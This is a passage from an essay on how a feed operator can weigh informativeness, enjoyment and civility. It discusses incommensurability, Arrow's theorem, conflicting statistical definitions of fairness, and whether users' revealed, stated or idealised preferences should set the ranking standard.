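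A feed's operator may find that no fixed rate of exchange between values fits all his judgements. A weighted average lets a high score on one value make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, a feed scoring 10, 10 and 1 averages 7.00 and beats one scoring 7, 7 and 6, which averages 6.67. If the low score is for civility, users who meet abuse in every thread may prefer the second feed. If the operator multiplies the scores, the first feed gets 100 and the second 294. Multiplying penalises very low scores more heavily than averaging does, and whether to penalise them that heavily is another value judgement.

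He may not need exact weights. A wins whenever informativeness gets more than 5/13 of the weight, or about 38 per cent, if enjoyment and civility split the rest equally. A colleague who would give informativeness 40 per cent and one who would give it 60 per cent can both choose A without settling their disagreement.

### Incommensurable or incomparable?

All this assumes that a rate of exchange exists. Values are incommensurable if they have no common unit, but Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, notes that philosophers have used the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reserves it for a good deal stronger idea, that neither of two things is better and they are not equally good either.

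Things can still be compared without a common unit, because they can be ranked even when the distances between them can't be measured. Two things are incomparable only if neither is better, they are not equal, and nothing else positive can be said about how their values compare. Whether two things are comparable is a question for feeds like A and B because each does better than the other in some respect.

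The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. But a slightly improved legal career, say with a somewhat higher salary, doesn't seem better than the musical one either, as it would if the two had been exactly equal. Raz, Derek Parfit and others used cases of this kind, and Ruth Chang gave the reasoning its name, the small-improvement argument. Applied to the feeds, it runs as follows:

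1. Feed A is neither better nor worse overall than feed B.
2. Feed A+, which is feed A with a clearer flood map, is better than feed A.
3. Feed A+ is not better than feed B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good. Since neither is better, none of the three usual relations holds between them.

If the argument is sound, no formula that gives each feed a single number can be right about A and B, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. The operator might instead give each feed a range, say 5.5 to 7.0 for A and 5.8 to 6.9 for B, and count one feed as better only if its whole range is above the other's. That leaves A and B unranked, as he wants. But the range for A+, 5.6 to 7.1, also overlaps with A's, so the clearer map no longer counts as an improvement.

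Raz concluded that the two careers are incomparable. He thought reasons often leave several options open, so a person can choose any of them without making a mistake. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues instead for a fourth relation, being "on a par". Her best-known example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal, yet their creativity still seems comparable. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang adds a mathematical proof that ranges of value cannot represent parity.

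To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, Chang imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is plainly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. She thinks a small difference in one respect can't make two comparable people incomparable. So Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up the line, and so on up to Michelangelo.

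Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument works like the old puzzle about the heap of sand. Taking away one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but taking away enough grains does. If "is comparable with" is as vague as "is a heap", a long series of harmless steps can lead from a true claim to a false one.

Vagueness may also explain the original cases. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. John Broome and others think that "better than" has borderline cases too. On their view, one of the three usual relations holds between A and B, but it is indeterminate which one. Broome also argued that vagueness rules out incommensurability in the strong sense. His argument depends on what he calls the collapsing principle, to which several philosophers have published counterexamples.

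The simplest reply to the small-improvement argument is that one feed is better and the operator doesn't know which. Someone who can't tell by eye which of two jars holds more sweets still won't be able to tell after a friend adds one more to the first jar. This doesn't show that neither jar holds more, or that the jars are incomparable. I find no flaw in the analogy, but sweets can be counted, and nobody has explained how to find the correct weights for informativeness and enjoyment.

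For the operator, these views differ mainly over whether more research could settle the question. If he is merely ignorant, learning more about users might settle it. If A and B are on a par or incomparable, or if "better" is vague, he could know everything about the users and still be unable to rank one feed above the other. He can then choose either feed, but he should present this as a choice rather than a finding established by the scores of 6.75 and 6.00.

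### Criteria that only rank

An operator who distrusts weights might stop scoring and only rank the feeds on each value. Take three new feeds, P, Q and R.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | P | Q | R |
| Enjoyment | Q | R | P |
| Civility | R | P | Q |

A person could compare feeds P, Q and R two at a time and prefer the one that ranks higher on more values. P beats Q on informativeness and civility, and Q beats R on informativeness and enjoyment. A consistent ranking would then put P above R, but R beats P on enjoyment and civility. Whichever feed the person picks, another beats it on two of the three values. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this cycle in 1785, with voters in place of values.

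In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) notes that researchers have since applied his framework to decisions with several criteria, by letting each criterion play the part of a voter. Arrow's conditions then become:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the procedure works whatever rankings the criteria produce.
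- **Ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** a feed that ranks above another on every criterion also ranks above it overall.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single criterion always gets its way, whatever the others favour.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two feeds depends only on how the criteria rank those two.

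If there are at least three options and two criteria, no procedure meets all five of Arrow's conditions. Arrow called these conditions value judgements, so an operator can reject one but then has to accept the consequences.

Many people would give up independence. The Borda count, which violates it, awards points for position. With four feeds, first place on a criterion earns four points and last place earns one. Suppose informativeness ranks them P, Q, R, S, while enjoyment and civility both rank them Q, P, R, S. Q gets 11 points and P gets 10. Then the teams behind R and S make their feeds more informative than Q, though still less informative than P. Q drops to last place on informativeness and to 9 points overall, while P keeps its 10, so P overtakes Q although neither feed has changed.

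The philosopher Susan Hurley doubted that the theorem applies to moral values. Voters can change their minds, so a voting system has to work for any set of rankings, but a value such as civility can rank the same options in only one way. Her point is a good one about a single decision, but a ranking system uses the same procedure on new posts every minute, and the criteria will rank those posts in many different ways.

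### How richer comparisons help

Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it meaningless to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) explains that the impossibility disappears once such comparisons are allowed. Without these comparisons, measuring how strongly each person prefers something does not remove the impossibility.

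For example, the first two feeds' scores add up to 18 for A and 19 for B, but if the operator doubles the informativeness scores, the totals become 27 and 24, and A wins. When nobody can say how a point of informativeness compares with a point of enjoyment, doubling one set of scores is only a change of units, like switching from metres to feet, and the totals are meaningless. The operator can add the scores once somebody can make that comparison.

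Comparing levels alone is enough to avoid Arrow's result. Suppose a 5 means "acceptable" on every criterion. The operator could then rank feeds by their lowest score, which is 4 for A and 5 for B, or by their middle score, which is 5 for A and 6 for B. Both methods favour B. Neither requires him to say how much enjoyment makes up for a loss of civility, but "acceptable" has to be equally good on every criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that an impossibility closely related to Arrow's arises if people apply very different thresholds when they award grades.

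Sen was writing about comparisons between people, which have some factual basis. Researchers can find out that one person is ill, hungry or unable to read and that another is not. It is harder to see what facts would show that an acceptable level of civility is as good as an acceptable level of informativeness. Sen's solution can therefore combine values into one score, but the operator has to supply the comparison between them.

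Someone combining several values into one score may also end up with too many acceptable formulas. Sen describes this "embarrassment of riches" in measuring poverty. The traditional measure counts the people below a poverty line. If the line is 100 pounds a week, taking 5 pounds from someone who has 20 and giving it to someone who has 95 reduces the count, even though the poorer person now has less. Economists have devised several measures that avoid this fault and satisfy other reasonable conditions. To narrow these to one, they have to keep adding conditions and stop just before the conditions rule out every measure.

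### Ranking only some of the options

Sen also argues that comparisons do not need to be complete or exact. Most people would accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. They can be sure of this even if they cannot put everybody's gains and losses on one precise scale.

An operator can treat weights in the same way. Suppose his colleagues agree only that informativeness should get between 30 and 60 per cent of the weight, with the rest split equally. Feed A beats feed B at some of those weights and loses at others, so he leaves them unranked. A third feed, C, scores 8, 3 and 5. It scores lower than A on informativeness and enjoyment and the same on civility, so A beats C at every weight in the range. C beats B only if informativeness gets more than half the weight, so he also leaves B and C unranked.

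The result is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. The operator can justify dropping C to anyone who accepts the range of weights. No feed ranks above A or B, so he can defend choosing either. Somebody still had to decide which weights were reasonable, but people can agree on a range more easily than on a single number, as they can with disputed probabilities.

He has to be careful with the words "not worse". It seems safe to say that a change is an improvement if it is better for one user and not worse for anyone else. Hedden shows that this rule leads to cycles if some options are on a par. Suppose that, for each of three users, A+ is better than A, while B is on a par with both. The operator considers three plans:

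| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | A+ | B | A |
| Plan Y | A | A+ | B |
| Plan Z | B | A | A+ |

X beats Y because it is better for user 1 and not worse for the others. In the same way, Y beats Z because of user 2, and Z beats X because of user 3. Replacing "not worse" with "at least as good" in the rule prevents this cycle. B is not at least as good as A or A+, so none of the three plans beats another.

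### Exact definitions of fairness that conflict

Even a single value can lead to conflicting goals if people define it in different ways. Suppose a classifier hides posts it labels harmful, and the operator wants it to be fair to two groups of users, such as speakers of two dialects. Each group writes 1,000 posts. Half of group 1's posts are harmful, as are a quarter of group 2's. These shares are the groups' base rates.

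The classifier has the same precision and miss rate for both groups. In each group, 80 per cent of the posts it hides are harmful, and it fails to hide 20 per cent of the harmful posts. Equal precision and equal miss rates both sound like fair treatment.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 500 | 250 |
| Harmful posts it hides | 400 | 200 |
| All posts it hides | 500 | 250 |
| Harmless posts it hides | 100 | 50 |
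| All harmless posts | 500 | 750 |
| Share of harmless posts it hides (false positive rate) | 20% | 6.7% |

In group 1 the classifier catches 400 of the 500 harmful posts. Those 400 are 80 per cent of everything it hides, so it hides 500 posts, 100 of them harmless. The same calculation for group 2 gives 50 hidden harmless posts, out of a larger total of harmless posts. A harmless post from group 1 is therefore three times as likely to be hidden, which seems unfair.

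Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general equation. If p is the base rate, v the precision and m the miss rate, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

The formula holds because the classifier correctly hides a share p(1 − m) of all posts and, for each of these, wrongly hides (1 − v)/v others. Dividing the share wrongly hidden, p(1 − m)(1 − v)/v, by the share that is harmless, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate. In the example, (1 − v)/v is 0.25 and 1 − m is 0.8, so their product is 0.2 for both groups. Multiplying by p/(1 − p), which is 1 for group 1 and 1/3 for group 2, gives false positive rates of 20 and 6.7 per cent.

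Chouldechova studied a dispute over COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind the software, answered that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. At those rates, if high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups and missed the same share of reoffenders in each, Black defendants who did not reoffend would be about 1.6 times as likely as white ones to be rated high risk.

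Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions. First, in each group, about 70 per cent of the people given a score of 0.7, for example, should have the property being predicted. Second, people who have the property should get the same average score in both groups. Third, people who don't have it should also get the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups have the same base rate, and they can nearly hold only if one of these is nearly true. The result applies to human judges and moderators as well as software.

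Other remedies also fall short. The operator could hide more of group 2's harmless posts until that group's false positive rate also reached 20 per cent. If the miss rate stayed the same, the classifier would hide 150 harmless posts and 200 harmful ones from group 2, and its precision there would fall to 57 per cent. The operator could instead require the classifier to hide the same share of each group's posts, but *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) reports that this definition of fairness also conflicts with the others when base rates differ.

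Better prediction reduces total unfairness. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows that for scores that are accurate overall, a weighted sum of the three kinds of unfairness equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups are spread between the two outcomes. Halving the error therefore halves the total, while changes that don't affect accuracy can only move unfairness from one kind to another. The weights come from the algebra, though, and Elzayn and Goldin do not claim that one kind of unfairness morally makes up for another.

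The base rates may also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that a rule can have equal precision and equal error rates if people adjust their behaviour to it. By Chouldechova's equation, their behaviour must then make the base rates equal, unless the rule makes no mistakes. An operator can hope for this but must still decide how to treat people in the meantime.

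Or one of the definitions may be wrong. The philosophical paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness. Someone who agrees could say that the classifier treats two posts alike whenever the evidence about them is alike, and that the rates differ only because the groups post different things. A harmless user in group 1 could reply that she bears a greater risk of a false positive because of what other people in her group write. They cannot settle this disagreement with mathematics, since fairness is, in Chouldechova's words, "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

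The right definition may depend on how the number will be used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal miss rates may matter most when a screening test leads only to a second look, and that equal false positive rates may matter most when the decision is whether to detain someone. By that reasoning, an operator who sends suspect posts to a human reviewer could aim for equal miss rates, while one who deletes them automatically has more reason to worry about false positives.

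### One index or several indicators?

The operator could publish a single score for his feed or report informativeness, enjoyment and civility separately. The United Nations Development Programme faced this choice when it created the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. Sen, who helped develop it, was at first sceptical of reducing so much to one number. Mahbub ul Haq, who led the project, persuaded him that only a single number could draw attention away from national income.

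In *Valuation Practices and the Cooptation Charge*, Glynos and Voutyras review a similar debate about putting a money value on things such as nature and voluntary work. Supporters say that the figures are easy to summarise and compare and help the public hold organisations to account, and that people tend to ignore what isn't counted. Critics answer that the figures can hide contestable value judgements behind an appearance of expertise, and that trust, care and friendship are undervalued because they are hard to price.

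Both sides have a point about feeds. An operator who reports only 6.00 for feed A hides that it did very well on informativeness and badly on enjoyment, which a team needs to know to improve it. If the next version also scores 6.00, civility may have fallen sharply while informativeness rose. But separate indicators do not remove the need for weights. A manager who looks at three charts and picks A has weighed the values in her head, and she may weigh them differently next month without anyone being able to tell.

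The two approaches suit different jobs. A ranking system has to put posts in order thousands of times a second, so it needs a score or a fixed rule. People who evaluate the feed have time to look at the values one by one. The operator can give them the separate scores, the weights his software uses and the weights at which the result would change. For feeds A and B, he could report that A leads as long as informativeness gets more than 38 per cent of the weight and the other two values share the rest equally. A critic who would give informativeness 30 per cent can then see that she and the operator disagree about its weight.

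## Can a user's own choices supply the standard?

So far the operator has had to find the weights himself or find colleagues who agree on a range. He could instead defer to the user, so that "she should see this post" means only "she wants to see it". Whether a post belongs at the top is then a question of fact about her, and the operator needs no theory of what is good for people. He still has to assume that a feed ought to give people what they want, but a company can state that value judgement in a sentence, and many people would accept it.

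What a user "wants" is less simple than it looks. The earlier example of the user by the river, with the flood article and the video of her cousin's wedding, illustrates this.

| Kind of preference | In the example | How the operator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed: what her behaviour suggests | She taps the video | Count clicks, likes, replies and minutes |
| Stated: what she says when asked | She says she wants more local news | Ask her about particular posts, or about her values in general |
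| Reflective: what she endorses on looking back | A week later she is glad she read the article | Ask her afterwards |
| Idealised: what she would want if she were fully informed and thinking clearly | Had she known how high the river would rise, she would have put the article first | He can only estimate it |

It may seem that the further down the table a preference is, the better the operator's reason to follow it, but the harder it is for him to establish what the preference is.

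### What the user does

Platforms already record behaviour, so revealed preferences take almost no extra effort to collect. There is also some reason to trust them, because watching a video takes up a person's time, whereas answering a survey commits her to nothing. Someone who says she loves documentaries but has never finished one may also be wrong about herself.

But people can choose only from what they notice. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) contrasts revealed preferences with "considered" ones, the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. If the flood article was in fortieth place, the user may not have noticed it, so her tap on the wedding video doesn't show which of the two she preferred.

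Behaviour also can't show what a user thinks of her own desires. Suppose two people click on a headline about a film star. One is happy to enjoy gossip, and the other wishes she could leave it alone. The second has a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have, but the platform records the same click for both. *Recommended Selves* (2026) concludes that a system meant to respect such preferences would almost certainly have to ask users about them.

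*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) uses a mathematical model to show why rising engagement is ambiguous. The model's users have inconsistent preferences, so they sometimes consume things in the moment that they don't really want. The platform can raise engagement by changing the features of its content, but whether this makes users happier or less happy depends on which features it changes. An operator might gain the same ten minutes by finding better articles or by cutting every video off just before the end, and the two could not be distinguished from the total alone.

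### What the user says

Asking people what they want can work well. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) studied members of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, who guessed how they would rate particular films. A member's guess predicted her later rating better than all the site's own signals combined, and adding the guess to those signals cut the forecast error by a quarter. Most of the films were already in the site's top hundred for that member, and within that group the site's predictions barely separated the films she would like from the rest. But members left most of the site's requests for a guess unanswered, and nobody will make a guess for each of a thousand posts.

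On social media, what the ranking shows people differs from what they say they want mainly on political posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 users and collected, for each one, the ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown first and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order and reported, for each post, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to be shown posts like it.

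The table gives the difference between the ranked posts and the most recent ones, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Ranked posts compared with most recent posts |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
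| Reader wants posts like this (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants posts like this (political posts) | −0.18 |

In the audit, users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but for political posts they preferred the ones they would have seen in chronological order. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to what they wanted to read about politics.

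Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from stated preferences. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty posts 1 if the user had answered "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest. These posts were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter had ranked first. But almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in Twitter's ranking.

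Milli and colleagues had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. A real platform, with more to choose from, might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome. They also tried breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more of their own side. That may well be a better feed, but users hadn't asked for the tie-break, so the researchers had added their own value judgement. Because they compared posts at one point in time rather than assigning people to different feeds for months, they could not show how any of these feeds would affect users over time.

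Asking people in more depth what they want does not guarantee a feed they prefer. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred the interview-based feed 40 per cent of the time and the baseline feed 38 per cent of the time. The interviews produced stronger feelings in both directions, which suggests that they changed the feed without reliably improving it.

### Does X's ranking match the values people profess?

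A user can say what she values in general instead of judging individual posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the stated values of 715 American X users with their feeds in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026).

The researchers recruited the participants in September and October 2024 and gave them a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A browser extension collected posts from their "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts they chose to follow, and from their "For You" feed, which X ranks for them. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, so the results depend on how accurate those labels are. For each value, the researchers estimated whether expressing it made X more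 or less likely to promote a post from a followed account into "For You".

They then used a rank correlation to compare each person's order of the 19 values with the order in which the ranking promoted those values. The correlation is 1 if two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.30 between people's values and the posts of the accounts they followed, but −0.15 between their values and what the ranking promoted. For example, X tended to promote posts about obeying rules and keeping to tradition, and to demote posts about caring and being dependable.

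A correlation of −0.15 is weak. It doesn't mean that most posts in the feed offended the person reading it, and the result differed by party:

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

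A second, preregistered study again found a negative correlation between values and ranking for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). The mismatch is therefore fairly well supported for Democrats and doubtful for Republicans.

Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched the user's values, but replies did not. This could explain the mismatch, because people often reply to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who replied to disagree with a post would then have seen more posts like it. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because the researchers had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Only 6.8 per cent of engagement was replies, which would be about 65. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs to be tested causally and with more data.

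Some accounts of the study go beyond its findings. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the study, likes and reposts made up more than 90% of engagement, and most of them were for content that agreed with the users' values.

X did not respond to a request for comment, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But Nikita Bier, its former head of product, posted on 18 August 2026 that the emphasis on replies was "no longer true". He wrote that in July the company had multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut ragebait (posts designed to make people angry) by an order of magnitude. That same month, Bier had announced a change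 favouring people who follow each other, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026).

The study's data were almost two years old by then, so they cannot show how X ranks posts now. Bier's post cannot show this either, because news reports of it give no data behind his figure, and less ragebait does not necessarily mean a closer match with users' values. But he conceded that angry replies had been causing people to see more of what angered them, which supports the mechanism Epstein and colleagues proposed.

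### Should a feed match a user's values at all?

Suppose X raised the correlation to 1. Each user would see the most of whatever value they rank highest, so a man who values dominance above everything would get a feed full of it. It would be odd to call that a success merely because the feed's ranking of values matched his.

A post can also express a value without serving it. Someone who cares about the sick may get more from a grim report on a badly run hospital than from ten posts praising kindness.

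The researchers don't treat a match as the final standard either. Epstein told 404 Media that "value echo chambers", in which people see only what fits their values, were a "very scary and dark reality". Bernstein said that feeds should mend social disagreements rather than make them worse. That aim is attractive, but a user who doesn't want to mend anything with her opponents could ask why her feed should pursue it, and she would not find the answer in her own stated values.

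One response is to let the user set the values herself. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that did this, with 141 and 250 people. Software scored the posts in each participant's own feed for Schwartz's values, weighted the scores by her priorities and reordered the feed. Participants could tell the reordered feed from the original without labels, though less well when they combined several values. Across 188 feeds, a rank correlation between the new and old orders averaged 0.06, meaning they had almost nothing in common. The experiments show that people can state priorities and recognise the result. They don't show whether people are better off with the reordered feed, which people may be able to judge only after some time.

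### What the user thinks afterwards

A judgement made after reading has an advantage, because the user then knows what the article contained. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) used such judgements in a large experiment, reported in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train one model to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, and the model of actual preferences a paternity scandal.

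In the main study, 6,488 new participants received an article chosen by one of the models or at random. They could accept it or take their chances with a random one, but afterwards everyone read the recommended article. Where the two models disagreed, the results were as follows, with all but the first on a seven-point scale:

| | Recommended for "actual" preference | Recommended for "ideal" preference |
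|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |

Participants gave the last three answers after reading, so all are judgements in hindsight, and they conflict. The "actual" model does better if the operator asks about enjoyment, and the "ideal" model does better if he asks about time well spent. He can't decide which question to ask by asking more users whether they enjoyed themselves. Khambatta and colleagues state the benefit in their title but acknowledge that neither approach is better in every respect.

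People may also report what they think a sensible person would say. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this by having 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 design a feed for an imaginary person. The participants found the result more satisfying than a feed that maximised engagement, and it contained more articles from sources that the ratings company NewsGuard considers reliable. The researchers had left out four people whose stated and revealed preferences agreed, so the study can't show how common a gap between the two is. A participant who picks news for someone else is also deciding what another person should see, as a feed's operator must, rather than reporting what she wants herself.

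Hindsight also has limits. A user who wasted an evening on videos may persuade herself that it was worthwhile. She can also judge only what she saw, so she won't regret missing an article she never knew about.

### What the user would want if she knew more

Railton bases his account of what is good for a person on idealised preferences, which are supposed to repair these faults. Such preferences have authority because they exclude the person's mistakes. If a user wants to read a post only because its headline falsely claims that a dam has burst, her wish gives the operator little reason to show it.

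Economists and computer scientists have looked for better ways to identify informed preferences. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) adds betting to majority voting and one other existing method of finding out what people want. In theory, the new versions work better when information takes effort to digest, but the paper leaves testing on real people to later research. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) designs a market to estimate how a buyer would value a piece of information if she were as well informed as possible. The paper describes a gap in this design, where a seller may keep back the most useful fact if a rival could cheaply cast doubt on it and the full defence would cost too much.

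An operator could test one fact at a time. He could tell a random half of the users who live by the river that their street is on the flood map, and see whether more of them then ask for flood articles. If the share rose from 20 to 50 per cent, he would have learned something about what people want when they know that one fact, but he would still be far from knowing what they would want with full information.

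David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that the idea of a fully informed chooser makes sense. In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), Sobel pointed out that knowing what a life is like may require living it. To compare all the lives open to her, a person would have to experience each of them, and each would change how she experienced the next. Wiping her memory between lives would leave her with nothing to compare. Some lives also depend on ignorance, such as growing up in a closed religious community without knowing any alternatives, and someone who knows them all cannot find out what that is like.

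Rosati argues in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) that so much knowledge would turn someone into a very different person, so a user could reasonably ask why that person's wishes should bind her. How information affects people also depends on their character. A vivid account of every flood in history might make one reader prudent and leave another too frightened to open the app, and it seems wrong to say that the second has discovered what is good for her.

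Railton's version already contains part of a reply, because he asks what a user's informed self would want her actual, uninformed self to want. A user who knew everything would have no use for an informative feed, but she could still want her uninformed self to want one. She might be a poor adviser, though, because she could find her former self so limited that she no longer understood what that self enjoyed.

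Another reply is to drop the requirement of full information and correct only mistakes that bear on the choice, such as the false claim about the dam. This seems better, and the operator can test it. But somebody has to decide which facts bear on the choice and how vividly to present them.

### Does authority rise as checkability falls?

It is at best roughly true that the easier a measure is to check, the less authority it has. A platform can count likes as exactly as replies, but likes fit people's stated values much better, so two equally checkable measures can differ in authority. Researchers learned more from MovieLens members' guesses than from behavioural signals, and anyone with the members' later ratings could check those guesses. If Sobel and Rosati are right, the preference that is hardest to establish may have no special authority.

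An operator can check that a user tapped a wedding video, but the tap alone doesn't show that she preferred it to an article about a flood. As evidence of what she wants, her behaviour may be harder to check than a plain answer to a question.

A user's preference gains authority when someone corrects a specific mistake behind it, such as a false belief or an impulse the user disowns. Corrections often require extra evidence, which is probably why better-founded preferences tend to be harder to establish, but being hard to check does not in itself give a preference more authority.

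Appealing to what a better-informed user would want also creates a danger. Isaiah Berlin warned in "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958) that people in power can claim to know what others "really" want and then coerce them in the name of their true selves. If an operator ignores what a user does, says and later reports, claiming that she would agree with him if she were better informed, she has no way to refute him.

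### Preferences that adapt to what is on offer

Sincere preferences can be a poor guide if people have come to want only what they can get. Jon Elster raised this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), whose title refers to the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive. They form without the person's awareness, unlike the preferences of someone who deliberately trains herself to be content with less.

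Sen worried that this distorts measures of welfare. A person who has been poor or oppressed all her life may learn to take pleasure in small things, and a survey of satisfaction will then miss how badly off she is. He cited a study from Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine. Almost half the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of the widows, whose health was probably no better. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in an Indian village who did not complain about their lack of clean water until a government programme led them to see it as something they could change.

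Being used to a bad feed is a far smaller misfortune, but it raises the same difficulty for the operator. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46 per cent of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26 per cent prefer algorithmic ones, but that among the heaviest users 38 per cent prefer chronological feeds and 44 per cent prefer algorithmic ones. These figures fit at least three explanations. The heaviest users may know best what the algorithm does for them, they may have got used to it, or they may use social media heavily because they liked the algorithm to begin with. Even the accounts a person follows are not independent evidence of her tastes, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them, as Milli and colleagues note.

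Defenders of preferences reply that adapting is often sensible. Most people who once wanted to be concert pianists are better off for having stopped wanting it. The philosopher Harriet Baber has argued that many supposedly adapted people are only making the best of poor options, and would take better ones if they could. The operator could test for this by giving a user a different feed for a month and then asking which she wants. If she asks for the old one back, her preference has survived a comparison. But the month with the new feed will also have shaped her taste, so her answer will still be influenced by the feeds she has used.

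Nussbaum would replace preferences with a list of capabilities that every society should secure for its members, including bodily health, the use of one's imagination and control over one's surroundings. Critics call this paternalistic. She answers that the list protects people's ability to do these things without requiring them to do so, much as someone with food in the house may still choose to fast. For a feed, this would favour making the flood article easy to find over making every user read it. But the list still requires the contested judgement about what is good for people that the appeal to preferences was supposed to avoid.

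### Paternalism and other people

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices for her own good without her consent. An operator risks it when he puts the flood article above the video the user would have tapped. John Stuart Mill objected in *On Liberty* (1859) that an adult usually knows her own circumstances better than anyone who wants to improve her, and is entitled to run her own life even if she does it badly. Many people make an exception for children. In an August 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 66 per cent of Americans supported laws requiring age checks to keep under-16s off social media (*Three in five Americans favour stronger oversight of social media companies*, The Straits Times).

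The usual reply is that the operator has to put something first anyway. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made this point about defaults, such as which food a cafeteria places at eye level. The point is correct, but it doesn't justify any particular order. The operator has to choose one, but he doesn't have to base his choice on a claim to know what is good for the user.

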